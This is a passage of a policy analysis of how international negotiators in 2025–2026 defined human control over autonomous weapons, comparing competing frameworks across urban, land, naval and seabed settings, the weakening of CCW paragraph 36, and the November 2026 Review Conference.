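The domain could have a small effect when a precaution is possible but risky, because the two standards might then lead to different conclusions. For example, a submarine captain could raise a mast to check for fishing boats, but an enemy radar might detect it. A lawyer who read "reasonable" as the more lenient standard might excuse the captain for staying hidden, although "feasible" also leaves room for military considerations.

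### Should control decide the context?

If the amount of control required depends on conditions, a commander may be tempted to treat every obstacle to control as a reason to require less of it. Human Rights Watch's principle that control should determine the setting in which a weapon is used would rule this out. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who reject a uniform rule, would still have to answer this objection.

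The objection is right about time and contact. A jammed radio link makes it harder to correct a mistake, but it does not make nearby civilians any safer. An army that expects to lose contact with a weapon should use it only where a decision made beforehand will remain valid. The objection is much weaker about the presence of civilians and the kind of target. The operator of a ship's gun that can fire only at missiles has fewer judgements to make than a soldier in a hallway, so requiring less supervision of the gun does not reduce anyone's protection.

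Ireland was willing to vary the form of control, but wanted to prohibit weapons over which people can't exercise appropriate control at all. One delegation at another consultation, in January 2026, also asked for a ban on systems that don't allow such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

### Weapons that move

Human Rights Watch also warned in May 2025 that weapons spread once they exist and that people may misuse them, whatever their makers intended. Iraq's Scud missiles are an example of such misuse. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the missiles, though inaccurate, were not unlawful in themselves, because Iraq could have fired them at troops in the open desert. During the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraq repeatedly fired them towards cities.

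UNIDIR raised a similar concern that naval weapons might move to other settings once people accepted them at sea. It pointed out that Aegis, designed for warships, already had a land-based version. The United States now operates Aegis missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. UNIDIR also noted that armed forces developed drones for reconnaissance and began arming them within years. Other countries may copy a weapon without matching its precision, so a good safety record in one navy would be little evidence that the copies are safe.

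Moving a weapon to another domain is not always dangerous. Aegis on land still aims at missiles, and people still supervise it. But even a defensive weapon may need changes, as the Phalanx gun did when the US Army adapted it to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. At sea, bullets that miss fall into the water, but near Baghdad they could have fallen on homes. The land version therefore fires ammunition that destroys itself in the air.

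The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, would do little about such moves. It would bar states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used" in compliance with humanitarian law. A weapon that is safe in mid-ocean can be used lawfully there, so a country could still sell it to a buyer who intended to put it in a harbour.

A better safeguard would be to approve a weapon for particular conditions and review it again when they change. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. CNA notes that these reviews normally consider how and where armed forces will use the weapon. A second review would have caught the problem with the Phalanx ammunition. Neither repeat reviews nor a uniform rule would restrain a government that ignores its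 own lawyers.

### Can every state read the term as it likes?

The United States and Russia object that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is too vague, and Russia has called the term subjective. At the May 2025 meeting, the United States argued that states already interpret human control and related terms differently, and that combining several of them in one standard would leave more room for disagreement. It preferred to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures for meeting them.

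Brazil replied that the necessary control varies with the weapon, the environment and the mission, and that it was the negotiators' job to clarify the term. Britain argued that people can't make informed judgements about a weapon or control its effects without considering the context.

Existing law supports Brazil and Britain on the need for variation. A speaker at a round table on precautions pointed out that the same precautionary rules may require different actions when the context changes (IIHL, 2021). The word "feasible" has this flexibility, and the United States accepts it. Russia's complaint is hard to reconcile with its request that each state choose its own methods of control, which would give states even more freedom than the term does.

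The American complaint is stronger, because governments disagree about what they would be promising, as South Africa and Australia do about preset limits. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said in its statement on the September 2026 report that references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the United States and Russia oppose any new binding rules, so clearer wording may not win them over.

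It could still make the term more useful to everyone else. At the May meeting, South Korea asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation, and Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice. The campaign group Article 36 described the term as shorthand for more specific obligations. An annex would help only if its examples were specific enough to show when control is inadequate. An example with only the instruction "limit the duration" would leave the crew of the seabed weapon free to choose three days or three years. An example that tied the time limit to the traffic in the strait, and specified who must check that traffic and how often, would give another government something concrete to dispute.

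## What a definition for every domain would have to contain

Governments need to agree on a rule before they write an annex of examples, because examples can only illustrate it. The rule has to be strict enough for the flat in the city and still usable for the armoured column, the warship and the weapon on the seabed. It must also forbid something in each of these places. Otherwise it would have the same fault that Article 36 found in the British promise of "human control", which is that almost any attack could satisfy it.

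A simple test is to take two attacks in each setting, one that a sensible definition should allow and one that it should forbid:

| Setting | Should be allowed | Should be forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | An operator drives a robot in, looks at the man in the hallway through its camera and decides whether to fire | The robot goes in alone and shoots anyone holding something shaped like a rifle |
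| Column | Munitions choose among the vehicles of a battalion that somebody saw on an open road a minute ago | The same munitions search the surrounding farmland 20 minutes after the last sighting |
| Warship | A gun fires at missiles in automatic mode, and an officer has just checked where the friendly aircraft are | The gun has been in automatic mode for an hour, the IFF is broken and nobody has checked |
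| Seabed | A weapon waits for submarines in a closed, patrolled channel and switches itself off after three days | The same weapon waits in an open strait with no time limit |

Both attacks in each row could use the same hardware, so a definition that describes only the weapon can't distinguish between them. Not everyone would sort the attacks this way. Human Rights Watch, for example, might well forbid both seabed attacks. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) would allow a more thorough test, because it collects realistic situations from several domains.

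### Limits on target, time, area and situation

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describes three ways people can control an autonomous weapon. They can limit the weapon by restricting its types of target, area and operating time, and by making sure it can be switched off. They can also control the situation in which it is used, for example by keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone. Finally, they can supervise the weapon and intervene.

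This approach works in every domain because one measure can partly make up for another. A navy that can't supervise a weapon on the seabed can still close the channel and set a timer. A ship's crew can't keep every aircraft away, but an officer can watch the screen. By contrast, under the five requirements drawn from the hallway, somebody had to be able to stop every attack, wherever it took place.

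The study made the right mix of measures depend on the circumstances and gave no figures, so a navy could set the seabed weapon's timer to three years and still be using one of the recommended measures. Some problems would also remain whatever other limits were set. An army could confine the robot to one building for ten minutes and warn the residents, but the robot still might not recognise that the man in the hallway was surrendering. The ICRC addressed this problem in 2021 by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

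### If-then rules with a strict default

Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted control to vary with the situation without leaving each army to decide how much it needed. They adapted Sharkey's scale into five levels, starting with the strictest:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack.
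4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to the mission's goals, and no human is involved after activation.

If-then rules set the level of human control for each use of a weapon according to the mission, the setting and the weapon. The strictest levels apply by default, and governments can relax them only by agreeing on an exception. Under an exception for warships, for example, level 4 might be enough if a gun fires only at missiles and an officer has checked the positions of friendly aircraft in the past ten minutes.

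Under the default, the operator who decides whether to fire is at level 1, and the robot that goes into the flat alone is at level 5 without an exception. A weapon nobody has thought of yet would also start under the strictest rules, and its owners would have to argue for looser ones.

The column is harder to classify because its level depends on what counts as "the target". The attack is at level 1 if the target is the battalion, which the commander selected, but at level 5 if the target is each vehicle, which software selected. On the seabed, both weapons are at level 5, so the default forbids both until governments write an exception for closed channels.

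With good exceptions, the scheme could pass in all four settings. The exceptions would be hard to negotiate in the CCW, which works by consensus, so a single government could block any of them. That might please supporters of strict control, but a government that wanted many exceptions could block the default first.

### What the commander knows and where the weapon may work

Kwik, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, starts from the person who deploys the weapon. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) combines five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Roughly, people must know the weapon and the situation, choose and set the weapon to suit the purpose, restrict the circumstances in which it operates, foresee what it will do, and answer for the result.

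These elements distinguish the attacks well. On the warship with the broken IFF, the gun works as designed, but the officer lacks awareness. The commander who sends munitions into farmland after 20 minutes has lost control of the context and can't predict whether they will hit tanks or tractors. The crew that lays a weapon in an open strait for an unlimited time can't predict which ships will pass over it.

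It is hard to decide how much awareness or prediction is enough. A commander who considered a 20-minute-old sighting adequate could claim to have met every element. Nobody can now predict with confidence how the robot would treat a man who drops a pistol and reaches for his identity card. If engineers solved that problem, the framework might allow the robot to go in alone. People who object in principle to machines killing humans would need a separate rule.

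Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. This is the set of conditions in which designers expect a car to drive itself safely, such as a motorway in dry weather. They add a "moral operational design domain", which also takes account of the conditions in which the system *ought* to operate. Their examples are cars and software for hiring staff, but the idea transfers easily to weapons. For the ship's gun, the domain could include a working IFF, so the crew would have to leave automatic mode when the IFF failed.

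A written boundary of this kind is easier to check than a commander's awareness. But its value depends on who draws it, because a government could declare that a crowded city lies inside its robot's moral domain. War also differs from driving. A car that leaves its domain can usually pull over, and other drivers aren't trying to push it out, whereas an enemy will jam sensors and lay decoys to push a weapon out of its domain. A weapon can also detect only some of its boundaries. The one on the seabed may be able to detect a broken mooring, but not the end of a war.

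### How "context-appropriate" disappeared from the term

The elements that the CCW expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 are the only candidate definition with the consent of governments that disagree on most other issues. Paragraph 36 is the main provision on human control.

The key term in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) was still "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text also used this term the following March, when Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the talks in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. During the final week, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead and covered context in a separate paragraph, as a set of factors for people to consider. The adopted report uses the chair's wording.

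The delegations disagreed about the new word order. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one afternoon's debate, records Israel's complaint that "human judgment and control" encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon. Israel wanted the wording to allow for judgement exercised through design, mission planning and activation. Britain preferred the new order because armed forces also use controls that are not human, such as limits built into a weapon.

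Portugal and Pakistan defended the old word order. According to Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, they feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean something a machine does by itself. Pakistan had earlier distinguished judgement, which answers questions such as whether a target is lawful, from control, which is the ability to act on the answer by starting, stopping or changing an attack. Greece accepted the new order because it thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise control.

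The change hardly matters for the ship's gun, because software that ignores slow objects is a useful control under any name. It could matter a great deal for the robot in the flat. An army might argue that the robot's program supplies the control by holding fire when it detects raised hands, and that a planner supplied the human judgement the night before.

Moving the reference to context also weakens the requirement. When control had to be appropriate to the context, a critic could object that a navy had too little control for a busy strait. If the navy only has to consider the context, it can answer that objection by saying it considered the traffic.

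### What paragraph 36 asks for

The version debated in the final week allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the weapon's anticipated effects would comply with the law. This follows the position of most governments in the dispute over timing. The ICRC did not object to indirect control, but it shared New Zealand's concern that determining what is lawful is not enough and that people must also act on that determination.

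One proposed addition would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which was impossible in air defence because threats arrive within seconds. The objection holds for the fast missile, which leaves a ship's officer 13 seconds. But a definition built around missile defence would repeat the mistake of building one around the hallway. It would also allow the operator of an explosive boat to attack without looking at the target, even with 20 minutes to do so. The drafters could have written an exception for attacks too fast for anyone to stop.

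Governments also disagreed about whether control measures, such as limits on a weapon's area and operating time, were mandatory or optional. Bangladesh warned that phrases like "can limit" and "include inter alia" could make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC said that all the measures were necessary, though their details would vary, and that the text was already general because it set no maximum area or duration. Canada, however, did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, so on its reading a navy could restrict the seabed weapon to submarines and leave out the timer.

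After the adoption, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the elements included a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and measures for exercising both. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

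Hankyoreh 21 compared the adopted report with the June draft and listed what the negotiators had removed. The losses include:

- the ban on using a weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires
- the clause against making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law
- the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable
- the limit on the number of engagements
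- a review whenever someone changes an existing weapon's targeting functions

The United States called the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects redundant, because another paragraph already required lawful use. Israel argued that the law requires attackers only to make a reasonable assessment of the expected harm, based on the information available. Austria replied that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objections and fully reflected existing law. If the United States and Austria were both right, keeping the ban would not have changed the law. The ban would also have forbidden the weapon in the open strait more clearly than any other provision, since nobody can anticipate which ships will pass over it in the coming year.

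### Who may change the target

In the week of the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep paragraph 36 as drafted. Under the paragraph's sub-points, only a human could change a weapon's targets or mission parameters, and people had to be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Hankyoreh 21 reports that the adopted text no longer requires a human to make or approve substantial changes to the target or mission. In a statement a few hours before the adoption, Turkey still interpreted sub-paragraph 36(d) as allowing functions such as navigation and self-protection within authorised parameters, so the negotiators may have cut or softened the clause that evening.

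Turkey's reading is largely compatible with the lost clause. A craft that steers around a rock is acting within its parameters, but one that finds no warships in its area and extends the search by 50 km is changing them. Self-protection is more difficult, because a craft sent to attack submarines could treat an approaching fishing boat as a threat and fire on it. A craft's authority to defend itself should therefore specify which objects it may attack and what it must do first, such as move away.

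The clause would have been easy to follow under water. If nobody can contact a weapon, nobody can approve a change, so the weapon must keep its original settings or stop. In the air, the clause would have determined what a drone could do after losing the vehicle its operator marked. The drone could look for that vehicle again, but it couldn't choose another unless the operator had authorised a substitute beforehand.

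### What deactivation can mean under water

The power to deactivate a weapon seems straightforward on a ship, where an officer turns a switch. On the seabed, it could mean a recall signal, a timer or a team of divers. A requirement to be able to "neutralise" a weapon is even looser, because almost any navy could claim to meet it on the grounds that it could eventually send someone to blow up its mines.

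A useful definition would ask how long a weapon can remain dangerous after people have decided to stop it:

| Means of stopping the weapon | Longest time it stays dangerous |
|---|---|
| Officer switches off a ship's gun | About a second |
| Weapon on the seabed listens for a recall signal once an hour | One hour, if the signal arrives |
| Timer set to three days | Three days |
| Divers and minesweepers | Months, as in the Strait of Hormuz |

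Instead of setting one limit for every weapon, negotiators could require commanders to state before launch the longest time the weapon could remain dangerous, and to justify that time by the traffic in the area and the chance of a ceasefire. A navy that could rely only on divers to stop its weapon would then have to admit that the weapon might threaten ships for months after a peace agreement. A maximum time has a precedent in the Hague Convention of 1907, which required unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them.

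A weapon that checks for a recall signal every hour but has no timer has no real limit on how long it can stay active, because the signal may not get through.

### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC asked governments in August 2026 to add two provisions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict all remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

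The words "presence, proximity or contact" come from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. That treaty covers mines *designed* to be set off by a person, whereas the ICRC's version covers weapons "designed or used" in this way. Adding "or used" closes a loophole, since an army could otherwise buy a robot designed to recognise vehicles and reset it to recognise people.

Besides the danger to civilians and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC warned that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire anti-personnel systems. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a target profile can't establish that these conditions are met. The adopted report left out a specific ban on these systems, but on 3 December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026)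 still argued for one.

Turkey, by contrast, opposed using the UN text as a basis for a binding treaty. Its statement on the text said that even sentences containing "must" reflected only existing duties, and bound each state only as far as it had already accepted those duties. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also denied that its consent showed that these sentences were customary law. A ban on targeting people would be a new obligation for most armies, so it could hardly fit Turkey's reading of the text.

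The two additions would be the most precise rules in the text, but they cover only what a weapon may attack. They would stop the robot in the flat. Because tanks and submarines are military by nature, however, the additions would not stop munitions from searching farmland for tanks on the basis of a 20-minute-old report, or a weapon from waiting years for submarines in an open strait. Those cases need the limits on time and area that the ICRC also supports.

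### The candidates side by side

The table shows whether each candidate separates the attack it should allow from the one it should forbid:

| Candidate | Flat | Column | Warship | Seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI and ICRC | Could allow both | Only if someone sets suitable limits | Only if the measures include a check for aircraft | Only if someone sets a short time limit |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes | Unclear what counts as the target | Only if the exception requires a check | Forbids both until governments agree on an exception |
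| Kwik | Yes, while nobody can predict the robot's behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no definite time limit |
| Moral operational design domain | Depends on the boundary | Depends on the boundary | Yes, if it includes a working IFF | Yes, if it includes an expiry time |
| Adopted UN elements | Could allow both | Depends on the commander's judgement | Depends on the commander's judgement | Could allow both |
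| UN elements with the ICRC's two additions | Yes | Depends on the commander's judgement | Depends on the commander's judgement | Could allow both |

Kwik's framework does best, though partly because it leaves so much to whoever applies it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is the safest starting point for a weapon nobody has studied yet. The UN elements are weakest in the flat, the setting that started the debate. Some of the answers would change if lawyers also applied the law of armed conflict, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The munitions in the farmland, for example, might be unlawful even if the commander had satisfied paragraph 36.

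The candidates could also be combined. The strict default could apply unless a commander had written down the conditions for using the weapon, and Kwik's elements would list what the commander has to know before doing so.

### Eight items

Whatever its form, a definition that works in all four settings needs to cover eight items. The middle column shows what a commander might enter for a weapon on the seabed:

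| Item | Possible entry for the seabed weapon | State of agreement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the decision | Submarines of one named class | Partly agreed: paragraph 25 describes a specific group, but a limit to military objectives by nature is disputed |
| Limits in space and time | Within 7 km of the capsule, one attack | Widely accepted in principle, with no figures and no limit on the number of engagements |
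| Expiry of authority | Three days after laying | Missing as a separate requirement |
| Loss of contact | No change of target or area, and the timer keeps running | Missing |
| Conditions for cancelling | Ceasefire, or the end of patrols in the channel | Disputed: governments differ on how long people must be able to intervene |
| Surrender and rescue | A buoy reports the position after an attack | A ban on targeting people is disputed, and rescue is missing |
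| Evidence of reliability in that setting | Trials with traffic from the same waters | Disputed and weakened |
| Named responsible person | The officer who approved the weapon, or a named successor | Responsibility is agreed in general terms, but naming a person is missing |

Authority to attack can expire before the weapon stops running. A drone may have fuel for six hours, but if its commander's information is reliable for only ten minutes, its permission to attack should end when those ten minutes are up. In the flat, the soldier's authority to shoot a particular man ends when the man drops the pistol. On the ship, permission to use automatic mode could lapse unless an officer renews it after checking for friendly aircraft.

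Negotiators have avoided figures because no single time limit would suit both a street and an ocean. They could agree on a method of calculation instead. Suppose that *n* civilian ships pass the weapon each day, it mistakes a fraction *e* of them for targets, and the commander accepts an expected number of wrong attacks *r*. The longest acceptable time in days is then:

*t* = *r* / (*n* × *e*)

If the weapon wrongly attacks one in 10,000 passing ships and the commander accepts at most 0.01 expected wrong attacks, it can stay active for about 17 hours in a strait with 138 ships a day, or 100 days in a quiet part of the ocean with one ship a day. Nine days in the strait would be about twelve times the limit.

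Anyone who sets a timer already accepts some risk, and doing the calculation requires them to state how much, though many people would find it repugnant to write an acceptable number of mistakes into a rule. The calculation covers only mistaken identity, so the limit might still need to be shorter to allow for a possible ceasefire.

The calculation is also only as reliable as the error rate used in it, which has to come from tests. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *N* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 ships without a mistake. An unarmed copy of the weapon could listen to that many in the strait in about seven months, while somebody checked its classifications against the ships' transponder signals. Where only one ship passes a day, the same test would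 take 82 years, so a navy would have to use recordings from elsewhere and show that they were similar enough. Nobody could collect 30,000 real surrenders to test the robot in the flat.

The June draft would have supported such tests by requiring weapons to be predictable and reliable. According to Hankyoreh 21, Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Russia, India and Israel called terms such as "traceability" unclear. A University of Nottingham representative then defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The adopted elements omit the requirement, but the chair said they still require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is weaker, because someone can understand that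 a weapon sometimes mistakes ferries for warships without knowing how often.

Turkey also declared that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. The test in the strait would need neither, since an inspector would only have to see which ships the weapon identified as targets.

Different weapons need different rules for loss of contact. A robot in a building should stop and hold fire, but a drone a few seconds from reaching a vehicle that somebody has marked may reasonably continue.

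Even a weapon designed to hide could meet the entry on rescue, because an explosion has already revealed that something was there. A buoy could float up from the capsule and transmit its position, which could bring help to survivors. The signal would reveal the site of an empty capsule and perhaps suggest where to look for other weapons nearby, a real but limited military disadvantage.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

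Governments could have started turning these items into a treaty at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Three days later, the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The expert group received a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, the legal news site Jurist reports. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the convention or a non-binding framework, but governments have postponed that decision until they finish drafting. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a binding protocol.

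The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding protocol. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, the count also includes states merely open to negotiating such an instrument. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered even the weakened elements a sufficient basis for negotiations.

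The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay in banning autonomous weapons that target people.

The legal form is still undecided, which could make drafting easier or harder. Governments may accept more detail in a text they expect to be voluntary, and armed forces could use all eight items in their manuals without a treaty. But a government that fears a binding text has a reason to keep every sentence vague until the form is decided.

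Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's two additions and strict time limits, because opponents would have no veto over the text. The United States and Russia never joined the landmine or cluster munition treaties and would probably stay out of this one too.
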